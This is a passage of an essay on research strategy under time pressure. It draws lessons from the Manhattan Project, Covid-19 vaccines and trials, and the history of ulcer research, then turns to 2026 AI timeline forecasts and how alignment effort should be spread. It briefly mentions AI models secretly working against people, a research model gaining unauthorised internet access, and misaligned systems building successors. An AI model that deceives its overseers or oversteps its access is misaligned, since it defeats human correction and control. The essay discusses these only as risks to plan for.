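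A fifth approach would add only three percentage points, which fits RAND's conclusion that extra approaches add little beyond three or four. They add even less if a single flaw could defeat them all. If the chance of such a flaw is 20 per cent, at least one of four approaches succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and adding more cannot raise that above 80 per cent.

Nelson also suggested a cheaper version, in which a programme starts several approaches and drops the weaker ones as its estimates improve, because preliminary studies cost little compared with full development.

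### The Manhattan Project

Nelson's main example was the American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The project needed a material that could sustain a chain reaction and a way to make it explode. One candidate was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate. By 1941, physicists had identified seven ways to separate it. The other candidate was plutonium, which was easier to separate chemically. But hardly anyone knew how plutonium behaved, and the project would have to make it in reactors that did not yet exist.

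In the spring of 1942 James Conant, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, wrote that five separation methods looked equally promising, but that some might start producing six months or a year later than others. He warned that anyone who discarded some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The project soon cut the list to two methods for uranium and also built reactors for plutonium.

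When General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, visited the Chicago scientists in October 1942, he asked how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for each bomb. They told him it was right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. That month he thought that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money. He also had factories designed and built before the research behind them was finished.

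Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, put most of its effort into a gun that would fire one piece of fissile material into another. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, assigned a small group to a backup called implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

The first plutonium from a reactor reached Los Alamos in April 1944. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, so the chain reaction would start before the gun could bring its two pieces of plutonium together, and the bomb would fizzle. By July, Groves and Oppenheimer had concluded that a plutonium gun would never work. Oppenheimer took two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around implosion. In case the physicists had misread their measurements, he wound down work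 on the plutonium gun so that the laboratory could resume it at any point in the next month and lose no more than a month.

The uranium plants were in trouble too, since neither method was enriching the uranium enough. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested adding thermal diffusion, a method the project had rejected at the start but a researcher had meanwhile pursued for the Navy. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. The project's leaders also stopped treating the methods as rivals, and by April 1945 they had settled on passing the uranium through all three plants in turn, each enriching it further.

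The Manhattan Project tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945, a year after it switched its plutonium work from a gun design to implosion. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August was a uranium gun, and the one dropped on Nagasaki three days later was a plutonium implosion bomb. The project might have produced a bomb by August with uranium alone, but it would have had none if it had relied on the plutonium gun, which had been Los Alamos's top priority.

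By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion in the money of the time. The two large uranium plants accounted for about $1 billion, the plutonium works for $390 million, thermal diffusion for $16 million and all of Los Alamos for $74 million. Pursuing several methods at once was therefore very expensive when each needed its own factory, but cheap at the design stage. The small implosion group cost a tiny fraction of the plutonium investment that it kept from being wasted.

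Rival approaches survived at Los Alamos because Oppenheimer assigned people to them, much as a funder could under the proposals of Wu and O'Connor. Their survival did not depend on slow communication within the laboratory, which held a weekly meeting for its scientific staff because its scientists wanted everyone to know how their work fitted together. Groves did restrict what people at different sites could tell each other, but for secrecy.

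The US government hurried to build an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. That deadline turned out to be wrong, since Germany never came close and surrendered two months before the first test.

### Vaccines on three platforms

Developing a vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The trade publication BioCentury notes that nobody had taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in less than four years. On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, the first of them by January 2021.

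The programme's leaders planned to back two vaccines on each of four platforms (general techniques for provoking an immune response). Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* quotes their reasoning that eight vaccines in parallel would improve the chances of delivering the doses in time. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes the six vaccines on three platforms they ended up with. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA, which instructs cells to make a protein found on the virus. Janssen and AstraZeneca delivered similar instructions inside a harmless virus. Novavax and Sanofi injected the protein itself.

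The protein platform was the only one of the three already used in licensed vaccines, so a cautious programme with money for just one would probably have chosen it. Yet the US regulator authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, Moderna's a week later and Janssen's in February 2021, while neither protein vaccine had US authorisation by January 2022. Funding only the protein platform would have delayed vaccination by more than a year, unless the extra money had considerably sped up development.

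The six companies' awards totalled about $10.9 billion, according to figures in *Covid-19 Vaccine Trials* (2022). AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi received almost $5 billion of this, or about $15 for every US resident. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) shows that none of the three had a vaccine in use in the United States at the start of that year. Other countries used AstraZeneca's and Novavax's vaccines, and the United States authorised Novavax's later in 2022, so the money was not all wasted. Total spending was much higher, at least $29.8 billion by September 2021, because the government also bought hundreds of millions of doses.

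Success was easy to recognise. At points fixed in advance, a board of independent experts compared infections among people who had received the vaccine and people who had received a placebo. The regulator wanted vaccines to be at least 50 per cent effective, and the first two proved about 95 per cent effective. Nobody then had to order a switch, because the companies worked independently and the government could distribute whichever vaccines the regulator had authorised.

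The companies saved time more by overlapping steps than by skipping them. Some ran animal studies during human trials or drew on data from earlier vaccines on the same platform, and most began large-scale manufacture before they knew whether their vaccine worked. But regulators accepted less safety evidence at first. They authorised the first two vaccines after a median follow-up of two months, whereas a full licence typically requires at least six. The trials were also too small to reveal very rare harms, such as the severe allergic reactions that later occurred about 11 times per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine.

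Spending saved less time in manufacturing. Companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021. Some supplies that used to arrive within a week took 4 to 12 weeks because manufacturers worldwide needed them. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's scientific head, had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls an order of magnitude too optimistic.

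The portfolio was also less diverse than its three platforms suggest. All six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same protein, the spike that the virus uses to enter cells. If the spike had been a poor target, all six could have failed.

### One large trial and thousands of small ones

Research on treatments for Covid-19 was far less coordinated. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* (Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) found 8,165 randomised trials in one register by February 2022, of which 17 per cent had reported results. In another database the share was 31 per cent. Many of the trials duplicated each other. By August 2020, more than 250 of the 1,568 trials then registered were testing hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug. The hydroxychloroquine trials competed with trials of other drugs for money and patients.

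Small trials of this kind rarely settle anything. Suppose a drug cuts deaths among hospital patients from 25 to 20 per cent. In a trial with 50 patients on the drug and 50 off it, more patients will die on the drug than off it about one time in four, purely by chance. The trial has only about a 9 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit, while a trial of 5,000 patients has a 99 per cent chance. Fifty of these small trials would also include 5,000 patients, but if only 17 per cent of the trials reported results, pooling those results would give about a 42 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit.

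The British RECOVERY trial put patients from many hospitals into one study of several drugs. Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, report that it began recruiting on 19 March 2020, nine days after its organisers submitted the plan. By 8 June it had enrolled 11,303 patients at 175 hospitals. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* attributes this partly to a lesson from a 1980s heart attack trial, whose organisers minimised the extra work for hospital staff.

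On 16 June, the trial's leaders announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29 per cent died with the drug and 41 per cent without it, so treating about eight such patients saved one life. Patients who needed only oxygen benefited less, and those who needed neither did not benefit. Glasziou and colleagues cite an estimate that the drug saved 650,000 lives worldwide in the second half of 2020, with a plausible range of 130,000 to 1.4 million.

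RECOVERY tested many treatments within a single trial, so its organisers could add or drop a drug without setting up a new one. *Dimethyl fumarate in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* lists ten treatments on which the trial had already reported. By February 2022, national treatment guidelines reproduced by Glasziou and colleagues recommended four of them and advised against the other six. The trial cost about $2.8 million for 47,289 patients, or roughly $60 each. REMAP-CAP, an international trial with a similar design in intensive care units, cost about $50 million for 9,742 patients.

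Concentrating more patients in the RECOVERY trial would have produced the dexamethasone result even sooner. The trial enrolled only about 15 per cent of British Covid-19 inpatients, and the share at participating hospitals ranged from 3 to 80 per cent. Knowlson and Torgerson calculate that if the trial had enrolled 50 per cent, it could have reported by 9 April and saved about 2,880 more British lives by mid-July. They assume that no other large trials would have competed for patients and that hospitals would have adopted the drug immediately, so the true number is probably lower.

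Preparation saved time too. REMAP-CAP was running before the pandemic. According to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, its organisers met about the new virus on 23 January 2020 and were recruiting Covid-19 patients by 9 March.

The trial's leaders could stop testing a drug, but they could not make doctors stop prescribing it. US hospitals gave hydroxychloroquine to almost half of their Covid-19 patients in March 2020 and to about 7 per cent in May, before RECOVERY had reported any results. Doctors had therefore cut back because of weaker evidence, which happened to support the right conclusion. Some of that evidence was worthless, including a widely reported study of the drug's dangers that *The Lancet* retracted in June because its authors could no longer vouch for the data. By contrast, use of the antiviral remdesivir rose from about 35 to 45 per cent of patients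 after a large international trial had found no effect on deaths, although an earlier trial had found that it shortened illness.

### Whether Covid-19 spreads through the air

On 28 March 2020, 17 days after calling the outbreak a pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media that Covid-19 was not airborne. Its experts believed the virus travelled mainly in large droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, so they advised people to keep their distance, wash their hands and clean surfaces. If the virus also travelled in tiny particles that float across a room, people would need better ventilation and closer-fitting masks as well.

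Here haste did concentrate opinion on a view that experts had held before the pandemic, as the mathematics of very tight deadlines predicts. Much of the WHO's advice on the question came from specialists in hospital infection control, who had learned to reserve the word "airborne" for a few diseases such as measles and tuberculosis. Their assumptions were therefore correlated, and researchers who studied how particles move through air had little influence at first.

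The evidence was harder to interpret than the results of a vaccine trial, because nobody can see which route an infection takes. On 10 March 2020, 61 people attended a choir practice in Washington State. One of them was ill, and as many as 52 of the others caught the disease. Floating particles would explain this well, but the singers had also sat close together and shared snacks. Sceptics pointed out that the virus seemed much less contagious than measles. Many officials also worried about using up scarce masks that hospital staff needed.

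In July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, who study airborne particles, published an appeal to recognise airborne transmission, with the support of 239 scientists. Within days, the WHO conceded that it could not rule out airborne transmission in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. At the end of April 2021, 13 months after the original post, it stated plainly on a web page that people could catch the virus from floating particles. It used the word "airborne" on the same page in December 2021, almost 21 months after the post.

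The WHO could have changed its advice at any time, but no result forced it to, and a public denial is awkward to withdraw. Keeping both possibilities open would have been easy, since people can open windows without knowing how a virus spreads. In March 2020, while scientists still disagreed about which route mattered more, the Japanese government was already protecting the public against both by telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact.

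### Ulcers and the absence of a deadline

Peptic ulcer researchers had decades to explore but neglected the right hypothesis for most of that time. Warren and Marshall published their discovery of the responsible bacterium in 1983, 29 years after Palmer had reported finding no bacteria in the stomach. Another 11 years passed before a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with it.

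Radomski and colleagues tested the usual story about Palmer's influence by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before his study. Of these, 145 mentioned acid, while only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those four discussed bacteria in any detail. The search covered one database and one language, so it could have missed some work, but a hypothesis with wide support would surely have appeared more often.

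Doctors had better reasons for their doubts than people usually recognise. Some replications had failed, surgery worked, and many doctors had come to think that ulcers had several causes, including stress. Ulcers became so common among soldiers in the Second World War that British doctors called them "war ulcers", which seemed to confirm the role of stress. Cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid remained the most effective and reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Because it worked fairly well, doctors had no urgent reason to question the theory behind it.

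These were good reasons to doubt the bacterial hypothesis, but weaker reasons for everyone to stop working on it. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and pointed out that a silver stain was needed to see them. Palmer cited their paper but used a different stain. Šešelja and Straßer, whose analysis Radomski and colleagues discuss, argue that supporters of the hypothesis could reasonably answer each major objection in the 1950s. One or two laboratories with the right stain might have found the answer decades earlier at little expense, but no funder or director was responsible for making sure that work on the hypothesis continued.

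The case suggests that a slow field is not necessarily diverse. Ulcer researchers had no deadline for agreeing, yet nearly all of them worked on the same kind of explanation. The warning about the stain was also already in print, so researchers needed to act on available information, and less communication would not have helped them do so.

### How long mistakes lasted

The cases differ greatly in how long people held on to a mistaken view after evidence against it had appeared.

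| Mistaken view | Early evidence against it | Change of course | Delay | Who could order the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gun will work with plutonium | April 1944 | July 1944 | 3 months | Oppenheimer and Groves |
| Covid-19 is not airborne | March 2020 | April to December 2021 | 13 to 21 months | The WHO, for its own advice |
| Bacteria do not cause ulcers | 1940 | 1994 | 54 years | Nobody |

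Authority explains part of the difference in speed. Oppenheimer could move most of a laboratory in two weeks, whereas ulcer researchers had to persuade their colleagues one at a time. But the WHO had authority over its own advice and still took more than a year to change it, so authority is not enough without a result that is hard to explain away. The plutonium measurements were hard to explain away because the physicists repeated them for three months and always got the same answer.

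A director with the authority to move everyone to a better approach can also, if mistaken, move everyone to a worse one. Oppenheimer limited this danger by making sure work on the plutonium gun could be resumed for a month and by leaving small groups on other designs. The WHO's experience shows the danger of having no such hedge, because many governments and hospitals followed its advice.

Few fields have tests as clear as whether a chain reaction occurs or how many people become infected, and alignment research mostly lacks them. Pursuing several approaches in parallel is less useful without such tests, because a programme's leaders may fund the right approach and then fail to recognise it.

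### The programmes that nobody remembers

People remember urgent programmes mainly because they succeeded, so the remembered programmes are a biased sample. Suppose nine out of ten famous programmes ran several approaches in parallel. This would not be evidence that parallel effort helps if nine out of ten forgotten failures had done the same.

Unusually, the failures among the Covid-19 trials can be counted too. The register that Glasziou and colleagues used contained 81 trials that, like RECOVERY, could change as results came in, many of them by adding or dropping treatments. Only 25 of these, or 31 per cent, had results available by early 2022, though this was better than the 17 per cent for randomised trials overall. RECOVERY also had the support of a national health service, which its imitators in other countries often lacked.

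Parallel effort has also failed on hard problems. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers tried many kinds of vaccine, but forty years later none had reached the market. HIV changes fast and hides well in the body, and these same obstacles caused very different approaches to fail.

Germany's wartime nuclear project may have made the opposite mistake, abandoning a good option because of a single misleading result. In 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and impurities in his sample made the result much too high. The German project relied instead on heavy water, a scarce material that came mainly from one Norwegian factory, which the Allies repeatedly attacked. The Americans built the first working reactor with purified graphite. Historians disagree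 about how much Bothe's measurement mattered, since other German scientists suspected the impurities and the army may have rejected pure graphite because of its price.

In the successful cases, the effect of trying several approaches at once is hard to separate from the effect of generous funding. Groves had the president's support and almost unlimited funds, and Warp Speed spent billions. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes a paper co-written by Lenfle that includes the first ballistic missile projects among programmes that ran parallel trials. Those were also military projects of very high priority. A poorer programme that split its budget four ways might have left every approach with too little money to succeed.

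Known scientific errors are a biased sample too. Historians know that the bacterial hypothesis was wrongly neglected only because somebody eventually revived it. Radomski and colleagues regard such cases as rare, since scientists usually stay divided when a good theory comes under attack. But nobody would count a good theory that was never revived, so the true number could be higher.

The histories better support the narrower claim that experts under time pressure often cannot tell which approach will succeed first. Los Alamos gave priority to a plutonium gun that could not work. The vaccine platform with the best record produced none of the first three US vaccines, and the drug that attracted the most trials early in the pandemic did not help hospital patients. Storytellers prefer surprises, so these examples may overstate how often favoured approaches fail. But in all three cases people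 wrote down their priorities before they had the results, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that the right choice was obvious.

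## What forecasts say about how much time is left

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. Several people who run AI companies or follow them closely expect AI to match or exceed human abilities by about 2029, while the median answer from one panel of experts and forecasters was 2050. Over the past 18 months, most forecasters underestimated progress and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The deadline for alignment research depends on what developers and governments do, as well as on when human-level AI arrives.

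### What forecasters expect, and when

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work, but not everyone who uses the term defines it. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, just after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027", also without a definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to score that prediction a year from now.

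Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. That means late 2028 to late 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years. He defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, and he proposes testing a system by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

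His co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes an earlier interview in which he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Hassabis's definition of AGI is closer to full AGI, which Legg's figures place in the early 2030s, somewhat later than Hassabis does. Minimal AGI might not affect alignment research much, since most people cannot do alignment research.

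Forecasts of automated research are more useful here. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists when company leaders expected AI to do all AI research and development: mid-2027 at Anthropic, March 2028 at OpenAI, and between 2028 and 2035 at Google DeepMind. It gives no date for Meta. For xAI, it instead lists superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2030.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather do research with AI and no human researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it will probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work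 before 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The much later median of 2050 comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). Lee reports that the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that surpasses the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. Automating all white-collar work is about as demanding a standard, so the two groups really do disagree. If the deadline came with AGI and had a constant hazard rate, a median of 2050 would mean an average wait of about 34 years. A wait that long would justify the slow six-person network with one round a day, but none of the forecasts for this decade would.

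### A large revision in three months

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, the group's forecasts became only slightly shorter (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027.

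Most of this last change came from a single investigation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, they had estimated a less than 4 per cent chance of this happening by November, even using their most aggressive model.

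METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the trend in several ways, and most of their dates fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on METR's finding and Anthropic's figures, so they could share an error.

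The finding matters to forecasters because doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the two sources of AI progress, more computing power and better software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate is about ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report.

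If better AI keeps speeding up the work that improves AI, a simple extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. If a shortage of computing power or good ideas stops this feedback, superintelligence could take far longer. These two possibilities are a reason to take seriously a forecast in which the probability of superintelligence arriving peaks soon and again much later.

Forecasts have also shifted toward longer timelines. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. A community that reorganised itself after each revision would have done so twice in little more than a year.

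### Who was wrong, and in which direction

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he too underestimated progress on two difficult tests, FrontierMath in mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro in programming.

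| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

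The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd attributes many of his errors to doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress followed the new one. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Fast progress on tests is therefore only partial evidence about when AI will transform society.

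Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the best result was 40.7 per cent. They expected 60 per cent on a test of simple computer tasks, and AI reached 72.6 per cent. A hacking test was the only one on which their forecast was too low by as much as 20 percentage points.

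Company leaders erred in the other direction. Todd suggests that what they predicted would take six months usually took six to 18. At the same ratio, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, although a rule drawn from short-range predictions may not hold that far ahead. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which is unsigned, had settled five predictions by September 2026. Four were too early, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger selects the most publicized predictions, so it probably exaggerates how often prominent people are wrong.

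The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. The website collects only failed predictions, so it cannot show how often forecasts fail, but it shows that leading experts have been confidently wrong about AI timelines before.

The scenario in *AI 2027* was also slightly too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. The scenario was still one of the more accurate forecasts, and it underestimated revenue.

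Forecasters of all kinds also tend to be overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for ranges that they were 90 per cent confident contained the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and varied that no answer could fall within more than half of them. A research community that plans around published forecasts should probably widen them in both directions.

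### Three events that could be the deadline

One possible deadline is the point when AI takes over most alignment research. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, focuses on it in *What's the short timeline plan?*. He hopes the first AI to speed up research greatly, for example tenfold, could do a century of human safety research in less than a year. By then, people would need a reliable way to tell whether that AI was secretly working against them, but not a full solution to alignment. This deadline probably comes first and requires the least. Cotra estimates that AI may already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, though METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, which are rarer in alignment.

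Alternatively, the deadline may be the day a developer chooses its method for training a decisive system. This could happen months before release, and outside researchers might not hear of it. Hobbhahn imagines a company that will follow a safety plan but accept no more than three months' delay. Researchers who found an answer after the method was chosen would then have to wait for the next system to use it, if people could still correct the first one. None of the public forecasts gives a date for this decision.

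The last possible deadline is when people can no longer reverse a mistake. A developer that controls every copy of a faulty model can withdraw it, but not after someone has stolen the weights, the numbers that define the model. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps the weights too. They also warn against letting such a system build its successors if the system has the wrong aims.

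Researchers may not notice when they pass one of these points. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is AI plausibly making progress twice as fast as the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. In the public version of an August 2026 document, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

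METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought the company had already met it. People with unusual access to the evidence could not settle whether a company had crossed a numerical threshold, and the three possible deadlines for alignment research are much less clearly defined than that.

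### Deadlines that people can move

Developers can postpone a deadline. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. From 20 September to 1 October the company also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In this case alarming evidence delayed development, whereas Frazier and Yu's model assumes that the deadline does not depend on the evidence.

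Together the pauses lasted less than four weeks, or about 3 per cent of a two-year timeline. They also applied only to OpenAI, so they would not have moved the deadline if a competitor was going to build the decisive system first.

A law could move it much further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States and pause advanced AI development (described in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, *Reason*, November). The bill has not become law and would not bind developers in other countries. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

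Some people who forecast short timelines are trying to lengthen them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, their forecast for 2027 will not come true, but that would not show it was wrong.

The amount of alignment research that can be done in the time left also depends on how much AI speeds it up. If AI halves the time left but doubles the pace of alignment research, researchers can still complete as many rounds of experiments as before. They complete fewer if AI speeds up their work less than it speeds up the development of more capable systems.

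### Why a single date is not enough

Two communities with the same median date can have good reason to choose opposite strategies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deadline will fall in either year 2 or year 10, and that a community can concentrate on the approach that looks best or spread its effort over several.

| | Chance of being right by year 2 | Chance of being right by year 10 |
|---|---|---|
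| Concentrated effort | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Spread effort | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the short timeline has probability p, concentrated effort produces a correct answer in time with probability 0.4p + 0.5(1 − p), and spread effort does so with probability 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p). Concentrated effort is better only if p is greater than 0.6.

| Probability of the short timeline | Concentrated effort right in time | Spread effort right in time |
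|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.465 | 0.590 |
| 0.55 | 0.445 | 0.470 |
| 0.65 | 0.435 | 0.410 |
| 0.90 | 0.410 | 0.260 |

Someone who gives the short timeline a probability of 0.55 and someone who gives it 0.9 both have a median of year 2, but the first should spread effort across timelines while the second should concentrate it on the short one.

Lifland and colleagues give a range of 35 to 65 per cent for the probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This range includes the break-even probability of 0.6. If the forecast is used as the probability of the short timeline, spreading effort is better by 12.5 percentage points at 35 per cent, and concentrating it is better by 2.5 points at 65 per cent. A community that considers every value in the range equally likely should therefore spread its effort.

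The most likely year can mislead even more than the median. Todd notes that *AI 2027* shows the course of events its authors considered most likely, which was earlier than their median. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10 per cent chance in each of the next three years. Her most likely year is 2027, but she still sees a 50 per cent chance that AI will arrive after 2030.

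A community may also be able to change its strategy. Suppose it concentrates its effort for two years and then, if the deadline has not arrived, spreads it out and reaches a 0.7 chance of being right by year 10. This is better than spreading effort from the start if the short timeline has a probability above one third. It works only if researchers can restart the approaches they neglected, which is easier if a few people have kept working on them.

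### Planning for the case where the work matters most

Some people argue for preparing for short timelines even if a short timeline is unlikely. If the deadline is near, only the people already working on alignment can help. If it is far off, there will be more researchers, more money and better AI tools to finish the work and correct early mistakes. On this view, researchers should weight each timeline by its probability multiplied by how much their work would change the outcome in that case.

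In the invented example, concentrating gains 0.2 on the short timeline and loses 0.3 on the long one. If later researchers could make up two thirds of that loss, leaving 0.1, concentrating would be the better strategy whenever the short timeline had a probability above one third. The threshold is the same for the community that changes its strategy after two years, because both calculations assume that people can later make up for most of the neglect.

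Hobbhahn argues that even people who expect longer timelines should consider short ones plausible (say, more than 10 per cent likely), and that there should therefore be a plan for them. A 10 per cent chance is a good reason for some people to prepare, but not for the whole field to change direction. At that probability, concentrating everyone's effort would lower the chance of being right in time from 0.74 to 0.49 in the original example.

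The main objection is that work may change very little on a short timeline. If two years are too few for any approach to succeed, concentrating might raise the chance of being right from 0.2 to only 0.22. It would still lose 0.3 on the long timeline, so it would be the better choice only if the short timeline were more than about 94 per cent likely. Later researchers also cannot always make up for early neglect. If a line of research needs eight years of work that must be done in sequence, a larger staff that starts in year 5 will not finish it by year 10.

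The argument also applies better to one person than to a whole field. A researcher who joins a field where nearly everyone is preparing for the long timeline may do the most good by preparing for the short one. If all her colleagues follow the same reasoning, nobody will be left on the slower work, and the next person to join should prepare for the long timeline.

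## How alignment researchers spread their effort, and their reasons

Alignment researchers pursue dozens of approaches, but AI companies have put hundreds of people on just one, which adjusts a model's behaviour by rewarding or correcting its outputs. Researchers do not agree on what will keep very capable AI safe. They come closest to agreeing on what to deploy, mainly because companies have to release something. Those who want to concentrate effort and those who want to spread it disagree about how soon new approaches can produce useful results and how likely the leading methods are to fail for the same reason.

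### Where the people and the money are

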